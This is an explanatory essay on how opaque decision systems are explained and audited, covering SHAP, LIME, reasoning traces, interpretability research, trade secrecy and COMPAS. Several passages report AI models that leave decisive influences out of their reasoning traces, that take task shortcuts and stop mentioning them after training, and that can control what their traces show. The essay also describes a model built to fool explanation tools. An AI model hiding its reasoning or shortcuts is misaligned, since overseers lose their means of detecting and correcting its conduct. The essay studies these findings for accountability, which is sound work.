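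Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations which add up a share for each input, only one division has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the shares add up to the actual score. This is an advantage over LIME, but the applicant probably wants to know how much her score would rise if she paid off her card, and the shares don't measure that. SHAP attributes 29 points to the card, but paying it off would raise her score by 48. If the bank's cut-off were 650, anyone who relied on the SHAP figures would expect her to reach 641 and still be refused, when she would actually reach 660 and get the loan.

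The exact calculation also becomes infeasible with many inputs. With 250 inputs, the number of combinations has 76 digits. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that computing exact values is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. The usual approximation assumes that the inputs are independent. A program that makes this assumption can have the system score a 20-year-old who has held a credit card for 25 years, then use that score in the explanation given for a real person.

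### Explanations from a company with something to hide

These impossible customers also make it possible to cheat. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that discriminated openly and still got innocent explanations. Their experiments included the data behind COMPAS, the risk score for American courts, and the trick had four parts:

1. One model decides on race alone.
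2. A second, harmless model decides on something irrelevant.
3. A detector learns to tell real people's records from the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP create.
4. The combined system sends real records to the racist model and artificial ones to the harmless model.

Real defendants therefore get racist decisions, while the explanation tool, which mostly tests the system on artificial people, describes the harmless model. A lender could in principle use the same trick to deceive an examiner who relied on these tools. *SHLIME* (2025) revisited the COMPAS experiment to look for combinations of the two methods that are harder to fool, which suggests that the weakness is partly repairable. But the repair addresses one known trick, and someone who studied it could design a new trick with it in mind.

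The attack requires deliberate fraud, and a company that tried it would leave evidence in its own code. For ordinary business, the more worrying argument is that a company doesn't need to cheat. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and colleagues (2022) consider cases where the party explaining a decision and the party receiving the explanation have opposed interests. They argue that a complex model has no single true explanation against which anyone could check the one given. The provider has enough freedom to produce explanations that nobody can contest, even without targeting a particular method.

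The loan example shows how easy this is. Suppose the vendor knows that its records of late payments are unreliable and would rather not draw attention to them. It can choose a reference customer who also has two late payments and scores 660. The applicant differs from that customer only in her card balance, so SHAP assigns all 48 points to the card and none to the late payments. If the vendor instead compares her with a customer whose card is near its limit, SHAP assigns 78 points to the late payments and none to the card, and both sets of numbers are correct.

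Bordt and colleagues seem to be right about the applicant's position, but a regulator could partly remedy it by fixing the method, the reference customer and the settings in advance, so that the vendor could not choose them case by case. The explanation would then depend partly on convention, like many figures in company accounts, but an applicant could at least compare hers with other people's. None of this matters much to an engineer who uses SHAP to find a fault in her own model, because she has no reason to deceive herself and can try another tool if SHAP gives a misleading result.

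### What a language model writes before it answers

Many language models now write out their working before they answer. This reasoning trace differs from the explanation Debevoise warned about, which a model gives when somebody asks for its reasons afterwards. The model produces the trace word by word, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. The trace is therefore part of the process that leads to the answer, unlike an explanation from LIME.

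A reasoning trace may leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers can test for omissions by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers, and picked out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A reader of the traces would usually have seen a plausible argument for the answer without learning that a hint had changed it.

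Both models are old by now, and a one-line hint is easy to use without thinking about it at length. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why a trace may nevertheless be informative:

- **Necessity.** Some tasks are so hard that the model cannot do them without writing out the steps. The important steps then have to appear somewhere in the text.
- **Propensity.** On easier tasks the model may write out its reasoning anyway, out of something like habit. The paper accepts that this is not generally robust, although it can still reveal misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed.

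Most business decisions about individuals probably rest on the weaker of these. A model needs a long chain of steps to solve an olympiad problem, but it could read a CV and decide to reject the candidate because of her age or surname before it writes a word. The text it then writes might discuss only her experience.

Models also need to write out their working for fewer tasks than before. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. These figures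 are estimates of difficulty and don't convert neatly into minutes of loan assessment, but they weaken any argument that a model must have shown its reasoning because the case was complicated.

Training can also make traces less faithful, even by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning a good grade without properly doing the task) reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, which would look like success to anyone who monitored only the text. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

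Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report on the model. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. If that is a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as frequent (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). In a comparable run where Google had stopped the penalty from reaching the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which makes it fairly likely that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often. The run was small and did not produce a production model, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems.

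A company might screen job applicants with a model that sometimes writes "the candidate is 58 and may retire soon" in its traces. The Google result suggests that training the model not to write such things might remove them from the traces without changing who is rejected, and the company would have destroyed its best evidence of the problem. Google cites its result as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

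Some models can also leave things out of their traces on request. Cheng cites CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on it than any current model, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark did not exist yet. A deployer who relied on its traces in the meantime would have been making an untested assumption.

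Traces are still worth reading, because one that mentions a forbidden reason gives strong grounds for an investigation. A trace may also reveal a good deal when the model has to work through a long insurance file. If a trace mentions no forbidden reason, that is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer designs that must write down long chains of reasoning to carry them out, since other designs could do the same reasoning where nobody can read it. An applicant may never see a trace at all, because vendors often hide them from customers.

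### Reading the network's internals

If models write out less of their reasoning, researchers have to examine their internal workings to see how they reach decisions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies those workings, changed direction. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

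A neural network consists largely of neurons, small units that each compute a single number from the numbers they receive. A neuron "fires" when that number is far from zero. Researchers once hoped to understand a network by working out what makes each neuron fire, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known such neuron, in a model that recognised images, fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, called *superposition*, was that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron when it has more concepts to represent than neurons.

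Researchers therefore trained a second model to untangle the first, and studied the second. This approach has the same problem as LIME, since the second model is only an approximation and may differ from the original where it matters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards more limited practical problems by December 2025, when it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

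In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that interpretability researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he found that the notorious neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they have in common. Other neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because what they detect has expanded by association. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

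In a rough audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative firing separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons, even by their most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer network designs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. This is a large qualification, because almost anything can count as one job if it is described broadly enough.

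*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion from the same company, addresses some of this worry by testing whether descriptions of neurons can predict their behavior. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and another model used it to guess whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy test because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with a simulation based only on its description. Where the neuron fired strongly, the simulation reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

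*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reached a compatible result by another method, looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, which explains why it fires for two such different subjects. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see what changed. Making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

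This work is promising as a test of faithfulness because investigators can switch off parts of a model and see whether its output changes. Suppose a bank's language model recommends refusing a loan and its trace mentions only the applicant's income. An investigator could look for neurons that represent her neighbourhood, switch them off and run the case again. If the recommendation changed, the trace would have omitted a factor that affected it. SHAP can vary only the inputs that somebody has listed, whereas this method could in principle find a concept, such as her ethnicity, that the model had inferred from several documents. The Goodfire and Anthropic work has not shown that anyone can do this reliably for a real lending decision.

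Several researchers doubt that the new results amount to much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at below 0.01%. The 0.01% and 90% figures conflict less than they seem to, because the two men are counting different things. A researcher could know what nearly every part of a model represents and still not understand how the parts work together to produce a decision.

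Showing how a system decided is harder when the model is larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token (a word or piece of a word) for its predictions to stay almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it must keep rises about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share for accountability, because a refused applicant or a judge cannot do anything with a list of thousands of neurons, even if each one is clearly labelled.

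In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a system to describe a network's internal state in ordinary sentences. As with any autoencoder, they check the description by testing whether the original state can be rebuilt from it. This is a better safeguard than asking whether the sentences sound plausible, but the reader again depends on a second model, and Durán and Jongsma's question about why she should trust it applies here too.

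All of these methods need access to the network's internals, and most of the published results come from open-weight models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron of a model before and after extra training, which helps an auditor find behaviour that somebody has hidden in the model. A banking regulator might want to run this check on a vendor that had adapted an open-weight model for lending. But the regulator would need the adapted weights, and the vendor can refuse to hand them over unless the law or a contract obliges it to. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models whose design the laboratories keep secret, though at least some of the techniques probably do.

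Proprietary secrecy can therefore block the remedy for technical opacity. The vendor could run the analysis and publish the result, but the applicant would then face the problem Bordt and colleagues describe, in which the other side chooses the explanation. Even a cryptographic proof that the vendor had run the stated method correctly would not show that the method gives faithful explanations.

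## The case for keeping decision logic secret, and the case against

Vendors often refuse to let outsiders examine their models, and some of their reasons are good. They want to recover their development costs and stop rivals from copying their models. They also worry that applicants and fraudsters would game published rules, and that disclosure could weaken security or expose other people's personal data. Critics reply that these reasons justify much less secrecy than companies claim, and that a company with a badly designed system would give the same reasons.

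### What the owners stand to lose

Suppose the vendor in the loan example spent $5 million working out which features of a payment history predict default, and the result is a one-page points table. If the vendor had to publish the table, a rival with no research to pay for could copy it and sell scores for less. Other vendors might then decide not to do such research. Vendors of simple models have the most to lose from disclosure because their models are the easiest to copy. Critics who want companies to use interpretable models and also publish them are asking for a product that is hard to make money from.

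Government agencies keep some decision rules secret partly because people might game them. Tax offices, for example, do not announce which entries on a return will trigger an audit. Cofone and Strandburg report that New York City's school officials defend the secrecy of their admissions lottery partly by arguing that parents would game it. Banks face the same problem with their fraud checks, since fraudsters are the people most interested in reading them.

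Protecting personal data is a good reason to withhold the records used to build a model. A lender that published its past borrowers' files to justify its scores would expose thousands of people's personal data and might break the law. But a points table contains no personal records, so privacy does not justify keeping it secret. Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold the weights of a large language model, which may retain passages of its training text.

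Some vendors say openly that they are protecting a business asset. In Stanford Rewired's *Data and Discretion*, an executive at equivant, which sells the COMPAS risk score, says the company does not release its algorithms because they are "a core piece" of its business. An interviewee in Built In's *What Is Black Box AI?* describes a provider's wish to protect its "secret sauce". According to IBM's *What is black box AI?*, creators who deliberately obscure their systems know exactly how those systems work.

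A statement like equivant's shows that the company could disclose something and has decided not to. It does not show whether the logic is simple or complex, whether it is worth protecting, or whether the company calculates its scores correctly.

### What makes something a trade secret

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets three conditions, and American law is similar:

- The information is not generally known, or easy to obtain, among people who normally deal with that kind of information.
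- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The holder of a trade secret does not register it, and the protection has no fixed end date. The law forbids stealing the information or betraying a confidence, but it allows a rival to discover the same information independently or work it out from a purchased product.

None of these conditions concerns complexity, accuracy or fairness, so even a one-page points table that scores people badly can qualify. The second condition does limit what qualifies, however. How the vendor weighs a late payment is valuable to a rival, who could copy it, but it is much less clear what a rival could do with the number of creditworthy people the vendor wrongly turns down. Cofone writes that "It's proprietary" is not an answer to a question about error rates. Graves and Katyal (2021), quoted by Cofone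 and Strandburg, observe that companies have learned to label embarrassing information a trade secret because the label can stall demands for disclosure.

### When publishing a criterion leads to harmful gaming

Cofone and Strandburg count behaviour as gaming only if it makes people look more eligible than they are. They argue that disclosing a criterion seriously increases this risk only if four conditions all hold:

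1. The criterion is a loose enough stand-in for what the lender wants to know that people can satisfy one without the other.
2. People can change how they do on it.
3. The change is cheap enough to be worth making.
4. The change raises their score without making them better borrowers, or showing more accurately how good they already are.

A lender might use two criteria, the applicant's payment record over several years and whether she writes "refinancing" as the purpose of the loan. Writing "refinancing" earns 20 points because past applicants who wrote it defaulted less often.

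| Condition | Years of payment history | Keyword in the form |
|---|---|---|
| Loose stand-in | Somewhat: reliable payers can lose their jobs | Yes: anyone can write the word |
| Changeable | Slowly, by paying on time | Immediately |
| Cheap to change | No: it takes years of paid bills | Yes: it takes a few seconds |
| Better score without better credit | Mostly no | Yes |

An applicant with 612 points who heard about the keyword could type it, reach 632 and get the loan, even though she would be no more likely to repay. Once everyone typed the keyword, the lender could learn nothing from it. The payment record does not meet the last two conditions. Cofone points out that someone who improves her payment history becomes a better credit risk, which is what the lender wants.

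SCHUFA's "age of the oldest credit card" is easier to exploit than a record of payments, though, because a person can take out a card and never use it. Even then, they have to wait years for the benefit.

Cofone and Strandburg make a similar comparison with a charity that wants committed staff. It could look for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, about 2,600 hours in total, or for a single ten-hour stint. Few uncommitted people would volunteer for five years just to get a job, but plenty would volunteer for ten hours. The short stint is also weak evidence of commitment even when nobody is gaming it, because people already volunteer that long to get into college or serve a community sentence. A criterion that is easy to game is usually a poor one to begin with, and the charity would do better to replace it than to hide it.

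Cofone and Strandburg allow an exception for accurate signs that people can drop at will. If the police know where a gang meets, anyone who enters the building is probably a member, but only until the gang learns that the police know and moves. Fraud checks probably rely on many signs of this kind, and the owners' argument for secrecy is very strong there. Cofone and Strandburg also concede that it is sometimes best to keep a gameable criterion secret because a better one would be too difficult or expensive to devise.

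For ordinary lending, secrecy also prevents people from correcting mistakes. An applicant who learns that each late payment lowers her score by 30 points has a reason to check that the late payments on her record are hers. Cofone and Strandburg cite a study by Wang and colleagues (2022), which found that publishing an algorithm may improve its predictions even when some people game it.

A company cannot easily argue both that applicants would game its rules if they knew them and that its system is too complex to understand. If nobody can work out how 250 inputs interact, applicants will struggle to work out which ones to change. The risk of gaming also gives the company little reason to withhold the rules from an examiner, who is not applying for a loan. If the company worries that the examiner will leak the rules, it can ask for a confidentiality agreement.

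### Whether innovation depends on secrecy

Trade secret law is based on the assumption that rivals will eventually catch up. If a company invents a glue, its competitors can buy a tube and analyse it, and the time this takes roughly reflects how hard the glue was to invent. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this assumption fails for decision systems. Each loan applicant sees only her own result, and only the lenders learn who repaid, so a rival has almost nothing to analyse. The owner may also have obtained its data cheaply, as a by-product of lending. The secret can therefore last much longer than the owner needs to recover its investment.

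Cofone and Strandburg think the innovation argument for secrecy is even weaker when the public has already paid for the tool. If a government agency designs its own tool, taxpayers have covered the cost. If it orders a custom tool, the developer can include the cost of research in the price and doesn't need secrecy to earn it back. They make an exception for off-the-shelf products.

Owners could reply that bespoke contracts often don't work this way. A vendor might spend $2 million developing a tool and hope to sell it to four counties at $600,000 each. It can offer the first county that price only because it expects three more sales. If the first county then publishes the tool, the others can use it for free, and the vendor is left $1.4 million short of its development costs.

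This reply is convincing for existing contracts if the vendor set its price assuming the tool would stay secret. It is less convincing for new contracts, because an agency can announce before anyone bids that it will publish the tool, and bidders can raise their prices accordingly. One county might not be able to afford the higher price alone, but four counties buying together could pay the same $2.4 million as before.

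Cofone and Strandburg also suggest that companies can often rely on patents, copyright or a head start in the market instead of secrecy. Critics tend to understate the owners' case on this point. Since the Supreme Court's *Alice* decision in 2014, it has been hard in the United States to patent a formula that runs on an ordinary computer. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the method it carries out, so secrecy may be the only protection available for a points table.

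A vendor that defends secrecy as a way to encourage innovation still has to show that its system is worth protecting. Cofone and Strandburg think the case for secrecy is strongest when a system is very accurate, and call it almost perverse to protect a poor one for the sake of innovation. Buyers also need evidence of quality, because if they cannot tell good scores from bad ones, secrecy rewards vendors for scores that sell, whether or not they are good.

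In hiring, such evidence was scarce. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) found that none of the popular hiring-software companies it examined gave the public access to its algorithms or concrete information about how they reduced bias. One vendor, Pymetrics, reported that companies using its software had increased diversity by 20–100%, but rejected candidates had no means of checking that figure.

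### Why critics distrust the company's own account

Cofone and Strandburg explain the attachment to secrecy using the principal-agent problem from economics. A principal, such as a homeowner, relies on an agent, such as a builder, whose work she cannot fully observe, and the agent may cut corners where she won't see. They treat companies that decide on credit, jobs or housing as agents of the public, because anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give them duties to it. The public can't fully observe these companies' work either, since people see the refusals but not the choices that led to them.

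The interests of a company and the people affected by its decisions first diverge when the company designs or buys a system. An employer with 100 good candidates for ten jobs loses almost nothing if its screening tool wrongly rejects 30 of them, since it can still fill every post, but those 30 lose their chance at a job. The employer therefore has little reason to pay for a better tool, especially if the mistakes affect people who are unlikely to complain. Interests diverge again over disclosure, which can bring the company lawsuits and bad publicity while most of the benefits go to other people.

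UnitedHealth's dispute over nH Predict, a tool that estimated how long patients would need care, fits this description. Cofone writes that the company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose. According to the lawsuit against it, patients who appealed a denial won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to fewer than 20 appeals and at most about 18 reversals. The company had a strong financial reason to avoid drawing attention to those figures.

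It is debatable whether a private lender is the public's agent. A bank works for its shareholders, and obeying the law does not make it an agent of the public, any more than keeping to the speed limit makes a driver an agent of other drivers. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge disagreement about how far a company's duties to the public extend, but set the question aside. Most of their argument holds even if the lender is not the public's agent. The company decides what to disclose and bears the costs of disclosure, while others receive much of the benefit, so it will tend to disclose too little.

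A lender would prefer to keep its model secret whether the model was excellent or terrible, so that preference is not evidence of the model's quality. For this reason, Cofone and Strandburg want companies to justify their secrecy claims, and to disclose more when a system's error profile (how its mistakes are spread across types of error and groups of people) looks suspicious.

Frank Pasquale, in *The Black Box Society* (2015), saw little evidence that innovation would suffer if companies could not keep their decision systems secret. Rebecca Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), argued that the privilege that lets companies withhold trade secrets as evidence in criminal trials protects them more than ordinary trade secret law does, and that encouraging innovation cannot justify withholding the information completely.

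Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that intellectual property can stop civil rights law from working, because people cannot prove discrimination by a system they cannot examine. They may not even know they have a complaint. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) alleged that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. The ACLU's lawyer said plaintiffs were hard to find because users don't know what they are not seeing. Katyal doubted legislators would act soon, so she proposed measures within companies, such as codes of conduct and impact statements, along with protection for whistleblowers. A whistleblower can expose a discriminatory rule without publishing the whole system, but only if someone inside the company has noticed the rule and is willing to take the risk.

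### COMPAS: a secret that may be simple

COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime, is a useful test of these arguments because its owner has kept the formula secret while describing it as fairly simple. According to Stanford Rewired, COMPAS dates from 1998 and has assessed more than a million people. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), collects up to 137 answers about each person and reports risk on a scale from 1 to 10.

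Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the court had used his COMPAS score and he could not examine how the company had calculated it. In July 2016, the state's Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *State v. Loomis*, reasoning that he could at least check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers. According to an account from Loyola University Chicago, the court held that a score must not determine a sentence but may be a relevant factor, for example in deciding whether a low-risk offender could avoid prison.

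The court also required reports that include a COMPAS score to warn judges about its limitations. One of the warnings is that the company has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs the factors. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote the law professor Brandon Garrett on the irony that the court relied on judges' freedom to discount the score when a judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

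Being able to check the inputs helps less than the court supposed. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* describes the case of a Mr Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of an erroneous COMPAS input. A prisoner who finds a wrong answer on his form cannot show that it changed his score unless he knows how much that answer counts. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) mentions other documented cases in which wrong criminal records produced wrong scores, and the people affected had no way to correct them after the decision.

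The vendor, equivant, disputes part of this criticism. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 items describe a person's needs and play no part in predicting risk. Rudin and her colleagues accept that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 of them. With 26 items and the 1% rate of typing mistakes that Rudin assumed, about 23% of forms would contain an error that could affect the violence score, rather than 73%.

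The vendor's representatives also wrote that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues understood them to say that the model is logistic regression on a small set of adjusted inputs. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If that is right, COMPAS is secret but has little technical opacity, and an expert with the formula could follow it. The defendant does not have the agencies' access, however, and gets the score without the formula.

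Rudin's group tried to reconstruct part of the formula from public records in Broward County, Florida. The vendor's guide for practitioners gave an equation in which age has a constant effect, so that each extra year lowers the score by the same amount. The researchers tested this in three steps:

1. They looked for people whose other risk factors were as low as possible. The lowest score at each age should come from someone like this.
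2. They plotted those lowest scores against age. If the guide's equation were correct, they would form a straight line.
3. The line was curved, so the effect of a year seemed to depend on how old the person was.

The vendor answered that the guide was an informal description, not a technical document. Rudin and colleagues were not persuaded, because the guide contained an equation.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica assumed the wrong relationship between age and COMPAS scores, and that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They cannot confirm this because they did not have the questionnaire answers on work, education or drug use. Secrecy may therefore have hurt the vendor too, by making it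 harder to rebut a charge that could have been mistaken.

Rudin's strongest argument is that courts may not need the secret at all. The three-rule list that matches COMPAS is short enough to give in full. It predicts an arrest within two years if a person meets any one of these conditions:

- He is male and aged 19 or 20.
- The person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

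This list flags every 19-year-old man, including those who have never committed an offence, and clears a 40-year-old with three offences. Rudin's group does not recommend using it, but points out that people can criticise it because they can read it.

Matching COMPAS's accuracy is also a modest achievement. The AI Incident Database describes a study in which COMPAS was correct about 65% of the time, compared with 62% for people recruited online and paid a dollar each. equivant objected that the study had not used an independent sample to validate its results.

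COMPAS is an off-the-shelf product, so the argument about bespoke public contracts does not apply to it. Rudin and colleagues accept that its developer invested years of research and that some protection for that work seems reasonable, but they argue that academics will build equally accurate models for free. This argument is persuasive for criminal justice, where much of the data is public, but less so for credit, where lenders hold the repayment records. The developer may have found a compromise, as Rudin and colleagues reported in 2020 that it was trying to publish its model under a patent.

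### Hidden reasoning traces

More recently, developers of language models have begun hiding their models' reasoning traces or showing users only a summary. They do this because a rival can train its own model on the traces of a better one, a practice called *distillation*, which is much cheaper than developing the same ability from scratch.

*Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which introduced OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024, says the company weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning traces when it decided to hide them. The last reason has merit because, as Google's accidental penalty suggests, a developer that wants to monitor traces should not train the model to make them look acceptable, and the unpolished text may be unfit for customers. This justifies hiding raw traces from the general public, but it is a weak reason to withhold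 them from an examiner.

Anthropic let users read the full reasoning traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Three months later, with Claude 4, it began to summarise the longer traces, which it said prevented misuse. Customers could still arrange special access to the full versions. Users of an open-weight model can read its traces without such an arrangement.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety argument to the commercial one. Copied models often lack the original's safeguards, such as resistance to users who try to trick it into producing harmful material. If that is right, the public also has some interest in preventing copying.

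An accurate summary can leave out what an applicant needs to find a mistake. Suppose a bank's model writes in its trace, "The second late payment has a different address. Probably the same person." The summary might read, "Reviewed the payment history and found two late payments." From the full trace, the applicant could see that the second payment might not be hers and that nobody checked.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes PART, a method intended to keep reasoning traces useful to readers while making them worse as training material. A small model rewrites each trace. It removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which carries little information for a reader but has a large influence on a model in training. It also moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that support it. People often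 find that order easier to read, but a model trained on it has to generate each conclusion before the steps that lead to it.

PART's rewritten traces kept most of the original wording. Ding and colleagues divided the original traces into segments and found a close match for 91% of them in PART's versions and 18% in the summaries. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the PART version was the nearest rewrite of the original 90.1% of the time and the summary 7.3%. Counting only which version came closer exaggerates the difference, as the average similarity scores were 0.950 for PART and 0.889 for summaries. In a survey with 31 completed questionnaires, most people judged PART's versions about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. The survey did not test whether they could find a mistake in the reasoning.

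PART was less successful at preventing copying. The researchers trained models on original and rewritten traces and compared their scores on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

| Size of the copying model | Trained on original traces | Trained on PART traces |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 32.71 | 22.08 |
| 14 billion parameters | 43.75 | 25.83 |
| 32 billion parameters | 54.17 | 46.88 |

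The largest model lost 7.29 points, or about two problems out of 30. A serious competitor would probably use a model at least that large, so a developer that fears such competitors may see little reason to give up summaries.

Savani and colleagues intervene earlier, changing how the original model chooses its words as it reasons. In one of their tests, the original could still solve 70% of mathematics problems, while a model trained to copy it from its reasoning traces performed worse than it would have without that training. But the method can also make the original less accurate. If a bank used such a model, its customers would then receive less accurate decisions because the developer was protecting itself from rivals.

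Both methods may be unnecessary when someone disputes a single decision. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that a rival can copy a model's reasoning ability with tens of thousands of traces. A refused applicant needs only one, which the developer could release to her, or to an examiner in confidence, at almost no commercial risk.

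## What courts and regulators make companies disclose

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly given people a right to the reasons for decisions about them, while letting companies keep their code, weights and data unless a court or regulator has a particular need for them. These rules rely on the fact that a lender explaining one refusal reveals much less than its whole decision logic. The difficult questions are how much an explanation must contain and who decides whether a claimed trade secret justifies withholding it.

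### A refused phone contract in Austria

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. According to the data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, Dun & Bradstreet gave general information about its data processing but did not say exactly where its data came from or how it had calculated the score.

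An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not providing the information, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't. A second Austrian court had to enforce this decision but did not know what to make the company do in practice, so it asked the EU's Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a company that uses automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The description must let the customer understand which of their personal data the company used, and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.

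The applicant who scored 612 could use that kind of explanation. The vendor might tell her, "With one late payment instead of two, you would have scored 624." Since the bank's cut-off is 620, she would know that correcting a single wrong entry would get her the loan. The vendor can calculate the new score by running its model again with one number changed, even if nobody understands the model. Unlike a LIME or SHAP figure, the new score is the model's own output for the altered record.

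The account is still selective, because the vendor chooses which change to report. It could tell her about the card balance and leave out the late payments, much as it could choose a convenient reference customer for SHAP. The duty to say which data it used, and how, should limit this, though a company with 250 inputs will have to leave out most of the detail to keep its answer readable.

The Court also held that a company does not meet its duty just by handing over an algorithm, since that is neither concise nor intelligible enough. datenschutz notizen adds that a detailed description of every step fails for the same reason. A company therefore cannot satisfy a request by sending hundreds of pages of formulas. The ruling is less useful to someone who wants the algorithm itself, perhaps to give to an expert, because the Court requires an explanation.

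The words "actually applied" matter for the explanation methods that companies buy, because a vendor that sends an applicant a LIME explanation is describing a substitute for its model. Whether a court would accept a good substitute is uncertain, but a company that relies on one should at least be ready to show that it matches the model in that applicant's case.

Dun & Bradstreet owed the explanation even though the phone operator had refused the contract. In the loan example, the applicant could therefore question the vendor directly. In December 2023 the same Court had held, in a case about SCHUFA's score, that a credit bureau itself makes an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on its score. However, the right covers only fully automated decisions, so a company can avoid it by having an employee make a genuine decision.

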